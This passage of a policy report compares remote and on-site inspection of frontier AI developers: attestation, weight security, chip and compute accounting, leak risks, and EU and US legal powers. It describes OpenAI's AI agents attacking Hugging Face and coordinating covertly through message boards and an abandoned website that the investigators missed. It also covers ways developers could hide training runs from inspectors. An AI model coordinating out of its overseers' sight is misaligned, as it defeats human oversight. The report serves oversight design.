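A developer could narrow this gap by providing attestation for its public service. Each server would send a signed report, and customers' software would refuse to connect if the hashes in the report did not match those of the tested model. Cai and colleagues see such checks by ordinary users as a main attraction of enclaves. A match would be strong evidence that the released model is the tested one, but the checks would not cover servers that never deal with customers. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom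 have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and that none has an independent technical way to check that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

When drug inspectors toured a factory by video, an employee held the camera and so controlled what they saw. Attestation removes much of the doubt about whether remote evidence is genuine. The signature shows that the evidence comes from a real chip, the nonce rules out a replay of an old attestation, and the hashes identify the attested software. But the developer still chooses which machines to attest, and attestation provides no evidence about the rest.

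## Inspecting on the developer's premises

An attested test covers only the machines that the developer offers for it, so inspectors may have to visit the site to learn about the rest. They can find out what a model is able to do without having a copy of its weights or going near the servers that store them. But somebody has to be on site to check the locks, look for tampered hardware and count the chips.

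### Four kinds of access to weights

"Access to the weights" can mean at least four things, and only one of them always requires a visit.

| Kind of access | What it helps to establish | Does it require a visit? |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a copy of the weights | What the model can do, tested on the inspector's own machines | No |
| Running tests on the weights | What the model can do, tested on the developer's machines or in an enclave | No |
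| Seeing how the company guards them | Who could copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice | Partly |
| Seeing the machines that store them | Whether the building and hardware match the company's description | Yes |

A copy of the model gives inspectors the most freedom, because they can run any test without the developer watching. It also gives thieves a second place to steal the model from. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, which Hurel and colleagues cite as an example of accidental exposure. White-box access through an API or an enclave allows nearly all the same tests, so inspectors of a closed model would rarely have a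 good reason to ask for a copy.

An inspector can judge how well a company guards its weights without reading them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public API carefully while leaving its weight storage, training machines or internal code comparatively exposed. Most of the evidence about weight security is digital, such as the list of accounts that can read the weights, the log of who used them, and the limits on how much data can leave the network. A remote inspector with read-only access could examine all of this digital evidence. The inspector could also hire security testers to try to smuggle out a dummy file the same size as the weights and see whether anyone at the company noticed.

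Digital controls protect less well against someone who can touch the machines. An engineer with a key to the server room could remove a backup drive, or attach a device like the one TEE.fail used to extract chips' signing keys. The company's access logs might not record either action.

### What inspectors can learn by being there

Inspectors on site can check whether doors are locked, compare the badge records with the people in the room, and follow cables to see which machines connect to the outside. They can ask a technician what happens to broken drives, then look in the bin to check the answer. A company could film all this for a remote inspector, but it would control the camera, as drug factories did when they were inspected remotely.

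A visitor can also take hardware away. Brundage and colleagues include destructive testing of hardware samples among the methods for their highest level of assurance. Laboratory staff would open up a few chips or circuit boards and look for signs of tampering. This gets expensive if tampering is rare. If someone had altered 2% of a company's chips, destroying 30 chosen at random would give about a 45% chance of finding an altered one. Raising that chance to 98% would require destroying 200, which would cost $6 million at $30,000 per chip. Laboratory staff would also have to be able to recognise an altered chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an unsolved research problem.

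Visitors can also talk to people who know the systems, and METR's six days at OpenAI give some idea of how this helps. The agents' messages often contained the word "PHASEONE". METR first took this for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects, and learned only on its third visit that it was an agent's name. METR also had only the 1.2 million message board entries that began with "zz", the agents' usual sign for a message. It worked with an OpenAI researcher to check whether it was missing anything among the other 18.8 million, and they concluded that those entries did not look like deliberate communication.

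An outsider could have done both of these things by video call if OpenAI's researchers had answered. METR thanked them for making time at short notice in a busy period, and it's probably harder to ignore someone who has come to the office. OpenAI also raised METR's limit for running its analysis agents from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which it could have done for a team in another country.

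Inspectors on site may come across systems that nobody listed. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many models besides its flagship, including research models, early versions for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An inspector who examines only the flagship can judge it correctly and still miss the company's riskiest system.

But visitors see only what they can access from the developer's premises and what falls within their agreed scope. In September 2026, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. METR's team had noticed agents sharing files through outside services, but thought these services carried only a small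 minority of the messages relevant to the attack. Both accounts may be right, since METR was studying one incident. Either way, outsiders searching the public internet found activity that a team inside OpenAI's offices had not reported.

The letter and Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also criticise the limits that OpenAI set on the visit. The criticism is fair, but it would also have applied to a remote investigation under the same terms.

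### Laptops, supervised rooms and data centres

In the lightest arrangement, the company issues the inspector a laptop and monitors it. The company can record what the inspector opens, block copying and switch the laptop off. If the inspector may take the laptop home, the work becomes a more secure kind of remote inspection. METR's employee-level access to Anthropic's systems suggests that at least one developer is willing to treat outsiders much like its own staff.

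Inspection in a supervised room is stricter. When a group of writers including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company agreed to let their lawyers examine its training data, which it had never shown to an outside party. Futurism reports that the lawyers could see the data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a locked-down computer without internet access. The case is good evidence that a developer under legal pressure will show outsiders some of its most closely guarded material if they come to its building. It is weaker evidence on how well inspectors can work in such a room. Inspectors who can't bring their own software or look anything up will take longer, and may have to ask the company for every tool.

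Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, where a buyer needs to see a competitor's secrets before the deal is final. The two sides set up a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space for the documents, and a "clean team" of people who may read them but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI inspectorate could, for example, let two of its ten staff read the details of a training method on site and tell the other eight only whether it matches the company's description. The eight would have to trust their colleagues, but fewer people would be in a position to leak the method.

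Data-centre visits are the least tried kind of on-site inspection. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible with today's technology, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. No AI safety evaluator appears to have published an account of inspecting a frontier developer's data centre, so the practical problems are mostly unknown.

One basic task would be to count the chips. Suppose a company lists 10,000 of them by serial number. An inspector could pick 200 numbers from the list and look for those chips in the building. Finding them all would be good evidence that the listed chips exist. To look for unlisted chips, the inspector has to pick 200 chips in the building and search for them on the list. If 2% of the chips in the building are unlisted, this has about a 98% chance of exposing at least one. This second check works only if the inspector chooses the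 chips and can enter every room. An escort who steers the inspector away from one hall can defeat it.

### Leak risks, remote and on site

Hurel and colleagues' report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, covers seven security risks of outside access. Google funded the work and has its own secrets to protect from evaluators, so the report may exaggerate the risks. However, evaluators also took part, and the report argues against blanket restrictions.

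Hurel and colleagues rate the risks by what outsiders can access, and do not compare remote work with visits. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access. They rate reading the internals as carrying a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Access to computing infrastructure is the hardest kind to detect and revoke, so they see a high risk that credentials will be stolen or that access will continue after the work ends. They call these ratings indicative, and they left government regulators out of their study.

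The table applies their seven categories to three ways of working. The entries are inferences from how each one operates, since nobody has measured the difference.

| Risk | Remote connection | Supervised room | Data-centre visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An intruder might copy the weights over the network, or train an imitation on the model's answers | Difficult if the computer has no internet connection or usable ports | A visitor might get near the drives |
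| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Documents on a screen are easy to photograph | Visitors leave with notes and memories | Visitors can see the hardware and its layout |
| Model manipulation | Possible if the account can change the model | Possible if the account can change the model | A visitor might tamper with a server |
| Safety bypass | A tester may learn a trick that defeats the safeguards | A tester may learn the same trick | Little risk |
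| Accidental exposure | Files may remain on the inspector's computer | Visitors may overhear unrelated secrets | Visitors may see other customers' equipment |
| Credential compromise | A stolen password may work from anywhere | A stolen password is of little use outside the room | A thief might use a stolen badge |
| Access persistence | The company may forget to close an account | Access normally ends when the visitors leave | A hidden device might stay behind |

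A supervised room protects best against thieves who work over the internet. Hurel and colleagues describe a case from August 2025 in which attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used the tokens to take large volumes of data. The attackers could not have used tokens for a computer with no outside connection.

The room protects much less against a dishonest person whom the company has let in. American prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software in its AI data centres, which an employee could reach without hacking. Hurel and colleagues also recommend measures that can make remote access safer, such as hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically. A developer might reasonably insist on a room for inspecting its training methods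 or raw activations, but the risk of leaks gives it little reason to demand one for ordinary model tests.

### The argument that visits are not yet feasible

In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". They preferred it for its security but thought it unfeasible for legal and political reasons. No world authority inspects AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material, and governments may see foreign evaluators as spies or a threat to their sovereignty.

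These are reasons to doubt that one country could soon force its inspectors into another's data centres, but they hardly apply to visitors from the same country or to those the company has invited. Tlaie and Farrell accept that voluntary visits are already possible. The team that visited OpenAI, an American company, in 2026 came from American organisations, so no government's sovereignty was at stake.

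Inspectors can work across borders without a world authority. The FDA, for example, regularly inspects foreign drug factories, whose owners let its inspectors in because they want to sell medicines in the United States. A large market could put similar pressure on AI developers. But governments may well guard a frontier data centre more closely than a drug factory, particularly if their armed forces use the models, so the fear of espionage is a more serious objection than the lack of a world authority.

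The security case for visits has also weakened since 2025. Many of the remote threats Tlaie and Farrell list are ordinary failures, such as a phishing email or an access key posted publicly by mistake, and a visit would avoid most of them. But the list also includes a rogue contractor, who could do at least as much damage inside the building. When Tlaie and Farrell wrote, they did not know whether secure enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. A trial by Pour Demain, the think tank where Farrell worked, has since shown that enclaves can.

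### Accounting for the computing power

A visit could be especially useful for checking that a developer has declared all its training runs. Inspectors can check this by accounting for the developer's computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes counting a declared use of the developer's chips only once someone has verified it.

Here is an invented example for a data centre with 10,000 chips over 30 days.

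| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days) | 7.2 million |
| Declared jobs | 6.1 million |
| Logged idle time | 0.5 million |
| Left to explain | 0.6 million (8.3%) |

The unexplained 0.6 million chip-hours are equivalent to 833 chips running all month. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula the inspector can use to estimate how many operations the chips could have done in that time. It multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the active time and the number of chips. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the total is about 8.6 × 10^23 operations.

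The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is about 12 times the number of operations in one month's gap, so a developer would need about a year of similar gaps to hide a training run of that size. In a single month's gap, the developer could easily hide a smaller job, such as fine-tuning an existing model to remove its safeguards.

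The gap may have an innocent explanation. Jobs crash and restart, and engineers run short tests that nobody records. Chips also often repeat calculations during training to save the memory needed to store the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run that an operator reports as 10^25 operations when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. Suppose the developer in the invented case estimated its largest job from theory, at 1.2 million chip-hours. If repeated calculations raised the true figure by half, to 1.8 million, they would account for the whole gap.

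A visiting inspector can improve this calculation in two places. The first is the number of chips. If the inspector finds 11,000 in the building, capacity rises to 7.92 million chip-hours and the unexplained part more than doubles, to 1.32 million (16.7% of capacity). Checking the job records more carefully would not have revealed this, because the error was in the capacity figure.

Electricity use can also help show whether the chips were working during the unexplained hours. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. If the 0.6 million hours were unlogged idle time, the chips would have used 360 megawatt-hours less than if they had been working, or nearly 8% of the month's total. An inspector could read the meter remotely but would have to visit to check that every cable runs through it. Power use also varies with the type of work, and Ansari found no published study of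 how often such readings raise false alarms, so an 8% difference might not be conclusive.

A visit does little to verify the 6.1 million chip-hours of declared jobs. A developer could hide a training run by overstating the computing used by a real job, for instance by reporting 1.3 million chip-hours for one that used 0.7 million. The extra 0.6 million would account for the hidden run, and the inspector would see the same racks of busy machines. To catch this, someone has to rerun parts of the declared job and measure how much computing they take. Baker and colleagues think this would probably require a separate group of chips that both sides trust. Researchers would also have to learn to recognise code and data designed to fool the rerun.

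### Second sites and rented chips

Every figure for the first data centre could be right even if the developer is doing undeclared training elsewhere. If the developer in the example also rents 3,000 chips from a cloud company, it gains 2.16 million chip-hours a month, 3.6 times the gap the inspector was trying to explain. Baker and colleagues therefore treat finding hidden data centres and accounting for known ones as separate tasks.

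Model weights can also be held outside the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues note that developers sometimes transfer custom versions of a model to a data centre that the customer controls. Inspecting the developer's own buildings would not show how secure that data centre is.

Inspectors can check a developer's use of rented computing through cloud companies, which already record which chips each customer uses and for how long for billing. The developer cannot alter these records. Ansari considers this source usable now, but each company sees only its own customers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a customer trying to evade a limit could divide its work among several providers, and suggests that providers share information. Otherwise, an inspector might not realise that modest accounts at different companies belong to the same developer. If the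 developer handed over all its invoices, they would also help the inspector find these accounts.

Cloud records don't cover a data centre that the developer owns and hasn't disclosed. A large one is hard to hide completely because it uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. A registry that tracked each advanced chip from the factory to its owner would help more, since the inspector would know how many chips the developer had bought. Ansari thinks such a registry could be ready fairly soon, but governments or chip makers would have to run it.

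Until then, inspectors would depend heavily on what people tell them. Building and running a secret data centre takes electricians, network engineers and accountants, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues regard interviews and whistleblower programmes as the methods closest to being ready, but cannot say how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about the secret work and how loyal those people are. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to anyone who reveals unaccounted-for computing.

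Sites used for hidden training may also become harder to recognise. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are far larger, but if the method scales up, a developer could split an undeclared training run among many small sites, none of which would seem worth inspecting.

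## What inspectors can legally demand

An outsider who wants to count a developer's chips, read its logs or test a model's internals needs either the company's consent or the legal power to compel access. A company that consents can set limits or withdraw its consent. The effectiveness of a legal power depends largely on the penalty for refusing.

### Three ways to ask a drug factory

An FDA investigator who wants to know whether a factory cleans a filling machine properly can visit, demand the cleaning records, or ask to see the machine on live video. American law treats these three methods very differently.

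The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets investigators enter a drug factory at any reasonable time if they show their credentials and give written notice, which can be given on arrival. In a factory that makes prescription drugs, they may examine records and processes as well as the building, but not prices or most personnel files. Refusing entry is a crime. Since 2012, a drug has also counted as adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if its maker delays, denies or limits an inspection, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. American officials can't force their way into a factory abroad, but they can stop its products at the US border.

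A company must also send any records that inspectors demand, within a reasonable time and at its own expense, and refusing is an offence.

Live video inspections were voluntary when GAO reported in November 2024. The FDA's June 2025 guidance kept them voluntary, and Congress does not appear to have changed this since, so a factory can refuse one without breaking any rule. A company waiting for the FDA's decision on a drug may agree anyway, as the nine factories inspected by video did, because the agency might otherwise delay the decision until someone can visit. A company with no application pending has much less reason to agree.

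### European powers over models

The EU's AI Act gives AI inspectors the closest thing to the FDA's powers. It covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of the "systemic risks" those models may pose. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and says its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026.

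Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can start by demanding the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a provider's model if the documents don't show whether the provider complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

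*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot obstruct a test by running the model very slowly. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

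On paper, these powers go further than anything outside evaluators are known to have received by agreement.

The Commission can also tell a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This helps keep test questions secret without a secure enclave. But it also removes one of the provider's main defences against stolen credentials, since nobody could check the logs to see what an intruder had done. A provider would have good reason to ask the Commission to keep its own log.

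The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically disqualify an expert, which matters because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the developers. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

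*Article 101* allows fines for withholding documents or access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million.

A rich developer might prefer a large fine to revealing something that would delay an important product. But in urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees a risk of serious damage and has preliminary grounds to think the provider broke the law. Refusing access would not by itself prove that the model was dangerous, so the Commission might need other evidence to use this power. Still, this power is closer than a fine to the FDA's power over drug sales.

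These powers may not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, which inspectors may most want to examine, because such models may never reach the EU market. According to the European Commission, providers must report a model while they are still developing it, once they know it will be among the most advanced. The Commission could therefore learn of some models before release, but it would still depend on providers to report them.

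### Whether European inspectors can enter the building

*Article 92* contains no power to enter premises. The implementing regulation's reference to hosting infrastructure more naturally means technical access to the machines than a visit to the data centre, and the regulation can only set out arrangements for using powers that the Act already grants. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, both explicitly allow the Commission to enter premises, so the lack of such a power in *Article 92* suggests that the Commission cannot enter a provider's building without consent to evaluate a model.

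It does have that power over some AI systems (the products built on models). ECIJA's *The European Parliament and the Council approve the Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. As amended, *Article 75* makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its maker's own model would generally qualify. The office also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

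The new *Article 75a*, published by the Future of Life Institute, lets the AI Office inspect these systems remotely or on site. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and record their answers. They may seal rooms and files for as long as the inspection requires. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, using the police if necessary. In some countries, a judge must authorize the visit. The judge can check that force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the inspection is necessary.

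The officials do not have to give the company any minimum notice. The AI Office's powers come partly from an older EU product safety law that allows unannounced inspections, and *Article 74* lets authorities carry out these inspections remotely where appropriate. European authorities can therefore have the legal power to inspect an AI product remotely, whereas an American drug factory can decline a video call.

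Enforcing a remote inspection may still be harder than enforcing one on site, because police can open a locked office but can't easily make an engineer share the right screen. *Article 75a* refers to the fines in another article, which in the Act as first adopted covered incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and went up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Under the article, a company may ignore a simple request for information, but any answer it gives must be true. It has to obey a formal decision. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. Such an order could have helped at a factory like Intas, but only if it had arrived before acid was poured on the documents.

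The power of entry applies only within the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have offices in Dublin, but they keep much of their research staff and computing in the United States. An inspector in Dublin may examine relevant data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", but it is less clear whether that includes files on a server in California that the Dublin staff can open. A visit to a small European office could reveal a good deal if those files are included, but otherwise the inspector may find mainly sales contracts.

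### The EU Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed, though Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

Its chapter on safety and security commits signatories to using qualified outside evaluators, in addition to their own tests, before they release a model that may pose systemic risk. Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

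Signatories promise that, after releasing a model, they will give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' questions without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow agreed rules on testing and publication.

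These commitments would answer several complaints about black-box testing. However, the company chooses the evaluators and judges what access is adequate, unless the Commission disagrees. A signatory that broke the code would not automatically be fined for it, but would have to convince the Commission that it had met the Act's requirements in some other way.

### The White House accord

The United States has no federal law that gives inspectors comparable access to frontier models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have controls that monitor its models in training and use, an internal team that checks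 the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

The accord set no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

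Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken such a promise.

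The December deadlines are easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. But the published commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, whether the work includes visits, or whether the public will learn the results. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a reputable firm and giving it only API access and a folder of policies. The auditor's powers will depend on a contract that the company negotiates and pays for.

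The accord may still help, because it gives boards and journalists something definite to ask about. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, also point out that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. But they report that the companies were already taking some of the steps, or had already promised to, so the accord won't be the reason for every auditor hired in December.

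Federal testing of models before release is also voluntary. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* explains that the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The developer decides whether to submit them. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

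### American powers that do compel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can legally require AI developers to provide documents, written answers and sworn testimony. If a company contests a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it. A company that disobeys the court can be penalized for contempt.

The FTC has used these powers on frontier developers. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had demanded records from Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

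An FTC investigation can look beyond the documents a company would choose to show an evaluator. But it is a poor substitute for routine inspection because it begins with a possible breach of consumer law. The FTC also has no general right to enter a data centre and run tests. Its powers may be more useful for strengthening voluntary promises. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards when the auditor had seen only a slide presentation, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

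California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also works mainly through disclosure. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They also send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, a risk that a law limited to products might miss.

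The Act does not create an inspectorate or require an outside audit. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. California's attorney general can subpoena records under the state's general investigative powers and seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty is a much smaller threat to a developer with billions in revenue than a European fine.

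New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and publish annual reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could develop into something like an inspectorate, but developers can be penalized only for missing reports and false statements, not for refusing a visit.

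The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create much stronger powers. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

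Anthropic has circulated a milder draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. That would be hard to prove if the developer had limited what the evaluators could see. Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation at the end of September. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

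The table compares the main powers over AI developers in December 2026.

| Source of power | Who inspects | What they can see | Where, and with what notice | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | The Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the model, code, weights | Mainly remote; the request sets a deadline | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, certain AI systems | The AI Office | Records, data, premises, staff | Remote, or on site in the EU; no minimum notice | Police can help officials enter |
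| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company accepts | The model, its reasoning, a version with few safeguards | By API or on site, as agreed | The company must prove compliance another way |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |
| FTC | FTC staff | Documents and testimony | Set out in each demand | Court order, then contempt |
| California law | No inspectorate; the attorney general can investigate | Frameworks, incident reports, risk summaries | Developers send or publish them | Up to $1 million per violation |
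| New York law (from January 2027) | A new state office | Safety protocols and incident reports | Developers send or publish them | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

None of these gives an inspector a routine right to enter an American developer's data centre in the United States, so for now an inspector can count the chips there only if invited.

### Protection for staff who report problems

A legal power to demand records is much more useful to inspectors who know which ones to ask for. FDA inspectors could examine records on their visits to Ranbaxy but needed an insider to tell them where to look.

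Staff at AI developers have had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

California's frontier AI law forbids developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These employees may report to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on their response. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must present clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

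Suppose a developer promises in its published framework that staff will review every serious alarm from its monitoring system, and a safety engineer discovers that nobody has read the alarms for a month. The law requires the developer to follow its framework, so the engineer can report a breach of the law without proving that a catastrophe was likely.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or a technician who notices an unlisted room of servers. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal, so it would help the technician much less if the servers were dangerous but legal.

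The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The law protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but might have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

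The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees. It would let whistleblowers who suffer retaliation seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay, and would bar employers from making them sign these rights away.

California's law offers whistleblowers no reward. Ranbaxy's whistleblower received a share of the settlement under the False Claims Act, which pays people who expose fraud against the government. That act might also reward someone who showed that an AI developer had lied to win a federal contract, but it would not reward someone who showed only that the developer had misled its evaluators or the public.

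## Choosing where to inspect for each kind of claim

Inspectors can read a company's records in their own offices, then visit to check whatever they couldn't confirm from the records. Drug regulators have tried several versions of this.

### How drug regulators combine records and visits

In the simplest version, a regulator uses records to decide whether to visit a site. The FDA wrote to factories that had never had a routine inspection, to find out whether they were subject to one. A letter costs much less than a flight to a factory that has closed. But a dishonest company can avoid a visit by sending tidy records, so bad records are a stronger reason to visit than good records are to stay away.

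Records can also focus a visit that the regulator has already planned. According to GAO, the FDA requested records from about 50 factories for this purpose in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. It planned to do this before more foreign inspections and to measure how well it worked. Two of the foreign regulators GAO interviewed were interested in reading the documents, interviewing staff by video, and then making a short visit to see only the processes they had been unable to verify. With all these designs, however, an early request for records shows the company what interests the inspectors.

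Several regulators can also share one inspection. Under rules that ICMRA (2023) wrote for a pilot, one regulator goes to the factory while others connect remotely and follow the visiting regulator's procedures, aiming to reach a single decision. The pilot included three inspections (ICMRA, 2025). In September 2023 the FDA visited a factory that was part of an application by the drug company Gilead, and Health Canada joined remotely. The factory failed, and the same two regulators inspected it again in May 2024. Between those two inspections, the Swiss regulator led one for Roche, and the FDA joined remotely.

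Korakianiti, in *ICMRA Collaborative Hybrid Inspection Pilot (CHIP)*, reports that after the factory failed the inspection, the regulators took a common approach and allowed no supply from it until it had resolved the problems. This is good evidence that regulators can reach a tough decision together when only one of them is on site. It is weak evidence of what remote inspectors can find, because the FDA's investigators were on site and might have found the same faults alone. Health Canada added a few findings of its own, but these concerned Canadian requirements. ICMRA does not say which team first noticed each of the shared findings.

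Japan's regulator observed one inspection remotely, but nobody took a camera into the filling room, so its observers could not understand how the room was laid out. They concluded that the approach relies heavily on trust in the lead regulator. Another remote inspector said the hardest task was judging aseptic work by video.

Companies also said that hosting a joint inspection took up to twice the resources of a routine one, partly because they had to answer two sets of questions under different countries' rules. ICMRA's table lists 12 of the pilot's 16 targets as fully met, three as partly met and one, on the transparency of decisions, as not met, although ICMRA says that 13 were fully met and three partly met. ICMRA extended the pilot to the end of 2025, with no more than five cases a year.

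The FDA has also been testing one-day visits. It reports that it had completed about 46 by late April 2026 and that most ended with no action against the company. Inspectors extended some visits beyond a day because they found significant problems. The agency does not intend these visits to replace full inspections, and a factory that passes a one-day visit might still fail a longer inspection. But a short visit that inspectors can extend would suit an AI inspectorate that mainly works remotely and needs to check a few physical facts.

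### Four levels of assurance

How much checking is enough depends on how much the inspectors are willing to trust the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this.

| Level | Length | What auditors get | What could still escape them | Rough cost | Feasible |
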